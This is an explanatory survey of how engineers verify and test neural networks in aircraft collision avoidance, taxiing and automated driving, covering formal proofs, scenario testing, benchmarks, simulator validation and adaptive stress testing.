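The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove things about it. The image classifier has about 2,000 times as many weights as the transformers, but some of the questions about it allow changes to only a single pixel. Transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLU, and the lines that bound those operations are looser. This matters for road vehicles because transformers are now the usual design for models that combine vision and language.

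The traffic-sign result is discouraging. Two of the three classifiers were right on more than 95% of German test images, but the best tool could not prove any property of any of the three. The 36 counterexamples it found are deliberately chosen pixel changes, so they are better evidence of how the classifiers respond to attacks than of how they respond to weather.

The verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place, and one from the winner. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, far more than any other tool. But the people who set those questions had removed most of those with counterexamples, so false proofs would be hard to catch. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other questions. I would not count the 200 as proved without a second check.

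Rounding is another source of error. Most proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round at every step, so a result very close to the limit can change with the software that runs the network. For the same reason, engineers have to verify the converted network that will run on the aircraft as well as the trained one. The competition's organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. This would be especially useful for tools like Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and which came second with no wrong answers.

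### Why the aircraft can still collide

Property 3 concerns two aircraft at most 1,800 feet apart that are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn moves the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways. Aviation counts two aircraft at the same altitude and within 500 feet horizontally as a near mid-air collision, so if these aircraft are at the same altitude, the advice covered by the proof comes too late to help. Whether they collide depends on what the networks advised over the previous minute or so, and on how the aircraft responded.

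Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion (a closed-loop analysis). They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed, all of which favour the system. They then looked for any encounter that begins outside the system's range of 60,760 feet and ends in a near mid-air collision.

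They searched backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small groups by position, speed and heading. The first, coarse version had about 1.27 million groups.
2. For each group, calculate where the two aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on every grid point, and keep only the points where they would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
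4. Repeat, second by second, until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are out of range. If no states remain, that collision cannot happen. If the aircraft are out of range, the search has found an unsafe encounter.

This method only has to run the networks, so it needs no bounds and works for any design.

Bak and Tran's analysis found unsafe encounters within a minute. When they replayed these with the original networks, without rounding, the encounters still ended in near mid-air collisions. In one, the intruder was fast and the aircraft so slow that a turn ordered as soon as the intruder came into range was not enough. In another, the intruder was coming from behind and the aircraft was already moving out of its path, but the system turned it back. In a third, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the angle θ jumped from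 −π to π. Both values describe the same direction, but the jump is a very large change in the network's input, which Bak and Tran consider a likely cause.

The case where the system steered back into danger also shows a weakness in the usual way of judging collision-avoidance systems, which is to compare the number of collisions in many simulated encounters with and without the system. A system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

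Random simulation was also poor at finding the failures. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same assumptions. At a constant altitude difference of zero, each batch contained about 17 collisions. When the aircraft were also climbing or descending towards each other, about one collision occurred in every 14 batches. The aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second in the same-altitude collisions, while the backward search found a collision at 882.

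When both aircraft could fly at a range of speeds, safety could be proved only if the aircraft using the system flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. That proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. At 964 feet per second, there was a collision again. The proof applies to a system that rounds its inputs before running the networks and checks for collisions once a second, so a manufacturer would have to build the same rounding into the aircraft's software to benefit from it. These results do not show that the original lookup table, or the current version of ACAS Xu, is unsafe.

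### Proofs that cover the whole flight

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) had already proved two simpler, notional systems safe over a whole encounter. These were VerticalCAS, which advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS, which advises turns. The paper worked forwards in time to calculate which positions the aircraft could reach. Bak and Tran point out that one such proof for HorizontalCAS assumed a single fixed speed for each aircraft and took 227 processor hours, while their method proved larger networks safe at the same two speeds in about a minute. But the forward method can include sensor errors, imprecise turns and slow pilot responses, which Bak and Tran's method left out.

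Forward calculations have trouble with long flights because each step slightly overestimates where the aircraft could be, and the overestimates accumulate until they include collisions that could never happen. One solution is to use the physics to work out when each advisory is safe, meaning that an aircraft following it will still have a safe advisory available afterwards. Engineers then check that the network never gives an advisory when it is unsafe. If that holds, an aircraft that starts in a safe state is still in one after the first advisory, and the same argument applies to the next. The proof therefore covers a flight of any length, though the verifier examines the network only one decision at a time. RSS uses similar reasoning for following distances.

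Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, approximated the safe regions with straight lines so that Reluplex could check them. They found thousands of unsafe advisories in a notional system. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) took the safe regions for vertical collision avoidance from an existing formal proof, proved safety without a time limit for some kinds of encounter, and mapped the regions of counterexamples for others. Engineers can retrain the network in those regions or use something else there.

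Some networks will not be safe in every encounter, especially if intruder aircraft can manoeuvre freely. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead calculates an upper limit on the probability of a collision, which is closer to how aviation sets its targets. The result also depends on the assumed probabilities of different manoeuvres.

### Cameras: no formula for a realistic image

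All of these proofs begin with a mathematically defined range of inputs, such as a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, but there is no mathematical definition of "all realistic images of a runway".

Boeing's experimental TaxiNet shows the difficulty. It uses a camera on the aircraft's right wing to keep the aircraft on the centreline while taxiing. From each image, a neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset p and its heading error θ. A simple rule written by engineers then sets the steering angle to

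φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,

which steers the aircraft back towards the line. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. The steering rule and the aircraft's motion are easy to describe mathematically. To complete the proof, engineers would also need to know what the network estimates for every image the camera could take from each position. Researchers have tried several substitutes for those images.

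The simplest way to define the images a proof must cover is to take real photographs and allow small changes to the pixels, as most of VNN-COMP's image questions do. This assumes that every image the aircraft's camera records will be nearly identical to one of the photographs. One set of questions in the 2026 competition covers indoor images from a camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s covers that distance in two millionths of a second. Allowing larger pixel changes does not solve the problem, because most of the added images would be meaningless patterns that no camera would record, and the network would probably fail on some of them.

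*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) uses geometry instead of photographs to check a neural network that lands an aircraft. The method calculates how a runway would appear to an ideal camera from each position, writes that calculation as a neural network, and attaches it to the front of the landing network. Standard verifiers can then check the combined network. This assumes that only the runway's shape matters in the image, so it leaves out shadows, glare and dirt on the lens.

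Another substitute is a generative model, a network trained to produce images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) trained one to produce the image TaxiNet's camera would see for a given offset and heading, with two extra inputs for other variations in the scene. Joining it to the controller created a network with four inputs, instead of one for each pixel of the downsampled camera image. The study proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway and move towards its centre for every image the generator could produce.

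Verification tools can now do the calculation. VNN-COMP 2026 included 60 questions based on this combined network, and nine tools answered all of them. It is still uncertain whether the generator can produce every image that matters. If it learned only from dry runways, the proof does not cover a wet one. The 2021 study therefore also measured how much of a set of real images its generator could reproduce, but that set could have the same gaps as the training images. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries a newer type of model on the same taxiing task and also has to test how faithful it is. Showing that a generator covers every relevant image is the same problem as showing that training data are complete and representative, and the proof cannot be stronger than that evidence.

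*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) groups the aircraft's possible positions into a few categories, such as left, centre and right, and uses test images to count how often TaxiNet confuses one with another. A program then calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, using this table of errors in place of the camera and the network.

This assumes that the test images are typical of service and that errors occur independently at the rates in the table. Suppose TaxiNet confuses left with right in 1% of images, and three such errors in a row would take the aircraft off the taxiway. If the errors are independent, the chance of three in a row is one in a million. If they come from a shadow that stays in view for several seconds, it is closer to one in a hundred. Successive images are not independent, as with the runway detector, so the second figure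 may well be nearer the truth.

An error table suits a camera network better in one respect, because it allows for the network's mistakes and lets engineers work out how they affect the aircraft. Engineers can also verify a simple backup controller that takes over when the aircraft drifts too far, without proving anything about the camera network. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* assesses this approach, called run-time assurance, among other strategies.

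## Simulation, test tracks and benchmarks

In scenario-based testing, engineers write down sequences of events, such as another car cutting in, and run the driving system through each one. This takes far fewer miles than waiting for the same events on the road, but the results depend on which scenarios the engineers chose and how closely the tests resemble real traffic. Engineers still cannot prove that a camera-based car will always brake in time.

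### Where scenarios come from

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo prepared for driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Waymo's software has changed since then, but the paper is an unusually detailed public account of the method.

Waymo's experts began by combining types of road user, starting and ending positions, traffic signals and manoeuvres. They removed combinations that could not lead to a conflict, such as two cars coming from opposite directions and both turning right, then checked the remaining combinations against US crash databases. Police reports contain little about the seconds before a crash, so Waymo also used video from studies that put cameras in ordinary people's cars, which gave it realistic speeds and accelerations.

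For the new cities, Waymo started from the scenarios it had used in suburban Chandler, Arizona, but dropped roundabouts and added light rail crossings. Its test cars met eight to nine times more pedestrians than in Chandler, and crowds of more than 20 were 50 times more likely in San Francisco. So engineers added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd, a scooter rider swerves out of a crosswalk, or a person jumps from the back of a delivery truck.

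The European Commission's regulation on fully automated vehicles distinguishes between ordinary traffic, critical situations and component failures. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests covered only critical situations that another road user starts. The company tests sensor failures separately.

### How one cut-in becomes 13,440 tests

Engineers describe a scenario at three levels, which the German research project PEGASUS introduced. Here they are for a cut-in on a motorway:

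| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| Functional | A slower car moves from the next lane into the space ahead of the test car |
| Logical | The test car drives at 20–35 m/s, the other car is 1–15 m/s slower, and the gap is 5–60 m when it starts to move over |
| Concrete | The test car drives at 30 m/s, the other car is 10 m/s slower, and the gap is 21 m |

The logical scenario contains 16 × 15 × 56 = 13,440 concrete scenarios if speeds vary in steps of 1 m/s and distances in steps of 1 m. Halving the steps gives about 100,000. Adding ten sideways speeds, ten vehicle types and five lighting conditions to the original 13,440 gives 6.7 million. At 20 seconds each, these would take more than four years of driving to cover a single functional scenario.

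One way to reduce the number is to draw the values at random, in the proportions that occur in recorded traffic. Engineers can then estimate the crash rate from the results, but most runs will be easy. Another way, which Waymo used, is to pick representative values and leave out details that should not matter. If a car pulls out of a driveway on the right, for example, it matters whether a parked van hides it, but it matters little whether the road has three lanes or five. Engineers can also use algorithms that look for failures, but each software release then gets different tests. Waymo preferred a fixed set so that it could compare releases.

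### Reference drivers

Testers compare the car with a model of a good human driver rather than simply requiring it not to crash, because some crashes are unavoidable.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, includes a model of a careful driver. The driver perceives a cut-in once the other car is 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 s to judge the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². If the other car holds its speed and the driver is closing on it at c metres per second, the gap needed (in metres) is

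gap = 1.75c − 0.46 + (c − 2.28)² / 15.2

for any c above 2.28. The first term is the distance closed in the 1.75 s before full braking. The second corrects for the braking that builds up during the last 0.6 s, and the third is the distance closed under full braking. At 10 m/s, the driver needs 21 m.

Suppose the gaps in the cut-in scenario are measured from the moment the driver perceives the cut-in, and every gap that closes counts as a crash. The careful driver then crashes in 3,024 of the 13,440 cases, and the automated car should avoid crashing in the other 10,416. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a crash is easy to avoid with a 60 m gap and unavoidable with a 5 m gap, so the most informative tests are near 21 m, which is about the gap the careful driver needs. A computer that starts braking after 0.3 s would need only about 12.5 m, so a standard based on human reactions allows crashes that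 a machine could prevent.

Waymo's reference driver is NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes an earlier version. NIEON's response time varies with the situation, because Waymo fitted it to recordings of attentive human drivers, who respond faster when a surprise develops faster. Waymo runs the model with braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, NIEON prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk when it was responding to someone else's mistake. No human is always this attentive, so NIEON is a stricter standard than the average driver.

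### Waymo's 2022 results

Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios in simulation, 48% of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist. It divided them into 35 groups by type of conflict. In each group, the car had to do at least as well as NIEON on both the number of collisions and the number likely to cause serious injury. A collision counted as likely to cause serious injury if the probability was at least 1.5% for a child pedestrian, or at least 5% for a collision between vehicles. Waymo also gave NIEON faster response times in the pedestrian and cyclist scenarios, which made those scenarios harder to pass.

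The car passed on both measures, but the paper does not give the scores, so outsiders cannot tell by how much. An average group has about 370 scenarios, so a car could fail several that NIEON passes and make up for them elsewhere. Kusano and colleagues argue that beating NIEON every time would be impractical, partly because NIEON always gets the best of three manoeuvres, while a real driver has to choose one. This is reasonable, but a dangerous fault that affects only a few scenarios could still go unnoticed in a group's total.

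More collisions do not always mean the software has become worse. In one group of scenarios, a new release had more simulated collisions with pedestrians because it braked early and hard, whereas the old version had braked lightly and passed close by. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and accepted it. The scenarios are also not weighted by how often they occur in traffic, so the results do not predict a crash rate.

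To check the coverage of its scenario library, Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over on the road. The library did not cover 106 of them (25%). Nearly half of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in ways nobody had listed. Waymo added the missing scenarios and emphasised that most of the events were already covered. A quarter is a large share for a library based on crash records and years of testing, and measuring how much the additions helped would require a new set of road events.

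In June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted a wider regulation for automated driving systems, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185. The January draft of its companion global regulation required cars to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A reference driver can help show that a car meets this standard, but only in the situations it models. Waymo's 2022 tests would probably not have caught the drive into a construction zone in November 2026, because no other road user started that conflict.

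### What each test environment can show

Waymo ran its whole evaluation in simulation, mostly with sensor data it had recorded on a test track. This is one of several ways to combine real and simulated parts.

| Environment | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded drives | How new software interprets real sensor data | What would have happened after a different decision |
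| Physics simulation, in a virtual world built from formulas | Crashes and rare events, in thousands of variations | Whether real cameras would record similar images |
| Simulators learned from driving logs | What happens after a different decision, with realistic images | Views far from the recorded route, or events unlike those in the logs |
| Hardware in the loop, where the car's real computer receives simulated inputs | Delays, overloads and electronic faults | How real sensors, tyres and brakes behave |
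| Test track | The whole car's response to a staged event | Busy streets, or weather on demand |
| Supervised road tests | Situations nobody thought to list | Rare dangers in sufficient numbers, or the outcome if the driver had not taken over |

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed experts at nine companies in six countries. Nearly all described moving from simulation towards real hardware and vehicles, but returning to earlier stages when the software or scenarios changed. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that companies can reuse recorded drives to test new software, but not after changing hardware such as the sensors.

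### Benchmarks and their leading scores

Researchers compare driving software on public benchmarks, which set the data and the scoring. An open-loop benchmark compares the software's output with a recording, while a closed-loop benchmark lets the software's actions change what happens next.

| Benchmark | Task | Score | A leading result |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Detect objects, or plan a few seconds of driving, from recorded data | Average precision, or distance from the human's path | CLOVER, lowest path error among the planners it was compared with (2026) |
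| nuPlan | Drive for 15 seconds in simulations based on 1,300 hours of recordings | 0–100 for progress, safety and comfort | PDM-Hybrid, 92 with reacting traffic (2023) |
| NAVSIM version 1 | Plan the next four seconds once, from recorded sensor data | 0–100 for safety, progress and comfort | TerraTransfer++, 95.5 (2026) |
| NAVSIM version 2, hard test | Plan, then plan again from nearby positions | 0–100 | TerraTransfer++, 59.4 (2026) |
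| Bench2Drive | Drive 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator | Share of route completed, reduced for each offence | SparseDriveV2, 89.2 (2026) |
| CARLA leaderboard 2.0 | Drive long routes in CARLA | Same principle | CarLLaVA, 6.9 (winner in 2024) |
| Waymo's simulated-agents challenge | Simulate up to 128 road users for 8 seconds | Realism, 0–1 | SMART-R1, 0.7855 (2025) |

The NAVSIM results come from *TerraTransfer++* (2026), the nuScenes result from *CLOVER* (2026) and the simulated-agents result from *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026).

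The two CARLA scores look very different partly because penalties compound along a route. Each collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6. A car that completes its route but hits another vehicle every 2 km would score 60 on a 2 km route and about 8 on a 10 km one.

NAVSIM version 1 calculates

score = N × D × (5T + 2C + 5P) / 12.

N is zero if the car causes a collision with another road user, and D is zero if it leaves the drivable area. T measures whether the car keeps a long enough time to collision, C measures comfort and P measures progress. A safe, comfortable plan with 80% progress scores 92 out of 100, and the same plan scores zero if it causes a collision. The human drivers' paths score 94.8 on NAVSIM, which the best software now exceeds. This does not show that the software drives more safely, because the humans lose most of their points for slow progress.

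The hard test in version 2 is more demanding because the software must also recover from its own first plan. The benchmark generates images from nearby positions and gives more weight to those close to where the plan ended. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), the weight is proportional to e^(−d²/0.2), where d is the distance in metres, so a position 1 m away counts for less than 1% as much as one at the endpoint. The benchmark multiplies the scores from the two stages, so 77% in each would give about 59. Scores can also change with the scoring code. CLOVER scored 87.2 on the regular version 2 test with the original code and 90.4 after an update stopped penalising software for breaking a rule that the human driver had also broken.

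The simulated-agents challenge tests how realistically the other road users in a simulator behave. This matters because cars replayed from a recording cannot respond to the car under test, and may drive into it if it brakes earlier than the human driver did. Each entry generates 32 possible futures per scene (*ECoSim*, 2026), and the score measures how closely these match what really happened in speed, distances, collisions and position on the road.

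Simulated traffic that scores higher for realism is not always safer. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest realism score, 0.755, crashed more often than one scoring 0.725. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) found that in about 6% of reviewed scenes, the realism score could penalise simulated drivers for being safer than the recording. In one such scene, noisy data made the human driver appear to hit the road's edge. Penalising good driving because of a recording error is a flaw, but a test simulator does need drivers who make human mistakes, so that the car being tested has to respond to them.

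### Why copying the human path is a poor test of driving

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan.

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, other cars replayed | Closed-loop, other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following formula | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| Same formula with very gentle acceleration | 48 | 66 | 54 |
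| PDM-Open, a small network that sees no other traffic | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver, a larger learned planner | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PDM-Closed, rules plus a short simulation of each option | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| The human's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The planner PDM-Open received only the vehicle's recent motion and the centre line of its route, yet it had the best open-loop score of any planner tested. Human drivers mostly continue along their lane over a few seconds, so a planner can predict their path well without data on other traffic.

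Errors also accumulate only in a closed loop. If a planner drifts 0.2 m to the left every second, an open-loop test still shows a small average error, because it puts the car back on the human's path before each new plan. In a closed loop, the car is 2 m off after ten seconds and may be in a situation unlike any in the planner's training data. Open-loop tests also give poor scores to planners that safely choose a different lane from the human.

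The closed-loop scores have weaknesses too. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) notes that the reacting cars use a formula similar to the car-following planner's, which may give that planner an unfair advantage. Even the human's path scores only 80 when the other cars react, down from 94, probably because they no longer leave the same gaps. nuPlan also gives every planner the exact positions of other road users, so it does not test perception.

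Newer open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving better than distance from the human path does. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for systems tested on both open-loop and closed-loop benchmarks. Distance from the human path had no significant correlation with the closed-loop driving score (−0.36 across seven systems), while the NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive score across eight systems. The collision component of the NAVSIM score alone reached only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for its progress component.

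One reason is that the collision scores were all between 97.8 and 99.5, so they barely distinguish the systems. Bench2Drive also penalises slow driving. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth of eight in the closed-loop ranking, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution. The correlation is uncertain because it is based on only eight systems. The closed-loop score also comes from a simulator, so the correlation is evidence about how to rank research software and does not show how often a car would crash.

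### What average detection scores hide

Detection scores usually count every object equally, so a detector can score higher while missing more of the people a car could hit. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 people, of whom 200 are in the car's path and close enough to matter. Detector A misses 500 people, all far from the road. Detector B misses 400, but 40 of them are among those 200. B finds 96% of people and A finds 95%, yet B misses one in five of those the car could hit.

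The total also does not distinguish scattered misses from long runs of misses, which are as dangerous here as for the runway detector. Missing 100 different people in one image each counts as 100 misses, and so does missing one person in 100 consecutive images.

The nuScenes detection score averages over ten classes, including traffic cones and barriers, so better detection of cones can make up for worse detection of pedestrians. It also averages over four position tolerances, the loosest being 4 m, so a detector that places a pedestrian 3 m from their true position, possibly in a different lane, still gets partial credit.

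In 2020, Jonah Philion, Amlan Kar and Sanja Fidler proposed an alternative: measuring how much a detector's errors change the path that a planner chooses. Missing a distant person on the pavement would then count much less than missing someone on a crossing. The weakness is that the score depends on the planner, so if the planner ignores a hazard, the detector is not penalised for missing it.

### Testing the simulator

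A simulator can hide a real failure or produce one that would not happen on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the first error false confidence and the second a false alarm.

Small errors in a simulator can change a test result. In the cut-in example, a car with the careful driver's timing needs a gap of 20.97 m at a closing speed of 10 m/s. A simulator that leaves out a tenth of a second of computing delay would give a required gap of 19.97 m, so a car that passes the simulated test with a 20 m gap would crash on the road.

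The new UN rules include a credibility framework, under which manufacturers must show that their simulations, track tests and road tests are believable. A June 2026 amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require them to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. The EU's existing rules describe the assessment in four parts:

- Management: the manufacturer records who built the simulator, which version it used and where the data came from.
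- Description: it states the simulator's assumptions and the tests for which it is suitable.
- Verification: it looks for programming and calculation errors, and finds out which inputs affect the results most.
- Validation: it compares simulated results with physical tests, using measures and tolerances chosen for the purpose.

In its 2022 checks, Waymo validated its simulator by repeating about 70 simulated scenarios on a test track with the same software before each launch. The simulator had to produce at least as many collisions as the track, and in most runs the simulated car had to be level with or ahead of the real one. These criteria guard against a simulator that makes the software look safer than it is. But the track tests used soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, so they provided much weaker evidence for the 52% of scenarios that involved other vehicles.

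*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) objects that frameworks for assessing a model's credibility rely largely on what manufacturers report about themselves. The frameworks also judge each model separately, although a simulator combines models of the sensors, car and traffic, often from different suppliers.

### Measuring the gap between simulation and reality

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran the same tests in four environments with a small indoor car. They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that steered directly from camera images, and the other used lidar and separate modules for detecting obstacles and planning. In two of the environments, a real car received either simulated sensor data (vehicle in the loop) or real sensor data with virtual obstacles added (mixed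 reality). The table gives the number of failed runs.

| Course and system | Real car | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult course, camera network | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Difficult course, lidar system | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, camera network | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room, lidar system | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

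The simulator overstated the risk of failure in the first row and understated it in the next two. When the researchers gave the lidar system the obstacles' true positions on the difficult course, it succeeded in all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, so its failures came from perception. The simulated car also moved differently from the real one, with a turning radius 45% too small on left turns, but using the real car in the vehicle-in-the-loop tests removed that error and the failures remained.

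The tests used few runs, a toy-sized car and a fairly simple simulator, so the failure rates do not carry over to a robotaxi company's tools. But the results show that a simulator can be wrong in both directions on the same course, so adding a fixed safety margin would not correct it.

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) reports a similar problem with a real vehicle performing fast turns. Peak sideways acceleration in the simulator was 3.5 to 11 times the real value, but body roll was only about a tenth of the real value. The simulated car was more than twice as fast, which could explain much of the difference in acceleration but not the difference in roll, because a faster turn should make a car lean more. The shape of the simulated path matched the real one much more closely, so engineers could trust this simulator for some measurements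 but not others.

If a simulator does agree with the road, engineers can use it to reduce road testing. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, at NVIDIA, paired n real drives with simulations of the same scenes and ran k further simulations. Compared with using the real drives alone, the variance of the estimated average falls by the fraction

ρ² × k / (k + n),

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. For the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, ρ was 0.995. With 781 extra simulations, 138 real drives gave as precise an estimate as 807 would have without simulation. With a correlation of 0.5, they would have been worth only about 175.

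The correlation is high partly because the simulator reconstructed the same drives and used the same driving software. New software might take the car further from the recorded route, where the reconstruction is less reliable. Luo and colleagues say that the method, which estimates averages, may not capture safety-critical performance. A simulator could predict the average distance between cars almost perfectly and still miss the few cases in which they collide.

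## Searching for rare failures

Even an accurate simulator produces few crashes if the driving system is good. If a system fails once in a million runs, engineers who choose runs at random will rarely see it fail. An algorithm that steers the simulation towards failures finds them faster, but what engineers learn depends on what they program it to find.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three goals. *Falsification* means finding any failure at all. *Most-likely failure analysis* means finding the failure with the highest probability in real operation. *Failure probability estimation* means working out how often the system fails in total. Suppose a car can fail in these ways:

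| Failure | Variants | Probability of each, per trip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A truck crosses the median at the last moment | 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| A cyclist falls in front of the car | 1 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Another car cuts in, at various speeds and distances | 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ |

Falsification might find the truck case, which perhaps no driver could avoid. Most-likely failure analysis finds the cyclist case. The total probability of failure is about 10⁻⁵, and 99% of it comes from cut-ins, which neither search necessarily finds. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that a method for estimating the probability also finds individual failures, including the most likely one. Estimating the probability is usually the hardest of the three tasks to do well.

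The algorithms treat the system as a black box, supplying inputs and recording the results without examining the code or the weights. They therefore work on networks far too large for a verifier, but they cannot prove that no failure exists.

### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement learner controls the environment and tries to make the system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) used it on prototypes of ACAS X for airliners, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend. The FAA supplied the prototypes as compiled programs, so the researchers could not see their internal state.

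Each search began with two aircraft on courses likely to bring them close together, drawn from a statistical model of US radar data. Every simulated second, the learner chose how the pilots turned, climbed or changed speed. ACAS X responded with advice, and the pilots obeyed it after five seconds, or three seconds for later changes. The learner's total reward for an encounter was

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + (R if the aircraft nearly collided, or −d if they did not),

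where p(x) is how likely the model makes each manoeuvre, R is a fixed bonus and d is the closest distance between the aircraft. A near collision meant coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so likelier routes to a collision score higher. Three manoeuvres with a probability of 0.1 each lower the learner's score by 6.9 points, while a single manoeuvre with a probability of one in a million lowers it by 13.8. The term −d guides the learner before it has found a collision, because passing at 600 feet scores higher than passing at 2,000.

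The learner used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices and returns more often to branches that have scored well, while still trying neglected ones. It chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing manoeuvres directly. By replaying the same seeds, it could return to any earlier moment without access to the simulator's internal state.

The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. The starting positions were already dangerous and the learner picked the manoeuvres, so these are not failure rates. Random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found no near collisions in the same computing time. In one near collision, the aircraft crossed in altitude during a pilot's five-second delay, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft.

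The most useful discovery was a failure involving three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates its advice between pairs of aircraft, and in rare cases each of the three received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same instruction and flew towards each other without gaining vertical separation. The development team already knew about this problem and was working on it, which is good evidence that the search finds real design faults. The encounter's probability density under the model was 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻¹⁶ for an encounter in which one aircraft was squeezed between two others. These densities help engineers decide which failures to look at first, though they are not the probabilities of the encounters happening.

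Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the system it was designed to replace, and rewarded the learner when one failed and the other did not. They kept the ten best results for each of 2,700 starting positions. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of these 27,000 results, and TCAS alone failed in 39. Large random simulations also favored ACAS X, which reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%. Engineers could compare two releases of a car's software in the same way to look for situations that the update handles worse. If a search finds no failures, though, they cannot tell whether the system is safe in the situations searched or the learner missed a failure.

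*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to a simulated car and replaced the tree search with a neural network, which found more likely failures with less computation. The paper describes plans to add more realistic pedestrians and sensors and to narrow the definition of a failure. The definition matters because, if any contact counts, the learner can earn its bonus by walking a pedestrian into the side of a stopped car. Some researchers therefore penalise the learner when the road users it controls break traffic laws, although real road users break them too.

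A search can target failures other than collisions. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) searched for errors in the flight paths that an aircraft's computer predicts, and found a turn that ran about 3 nautical miles past its intended end.

### Estimating how often a system fails

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, so they provide little information about the total risk. Random simulation can estimate the total risk, but it needs about 1 / (μr²) runs to estimate a failure probability μ with a typical relative error of r. If μ is 10⁻⁶ and r is 10%, that is about 100 million runs.

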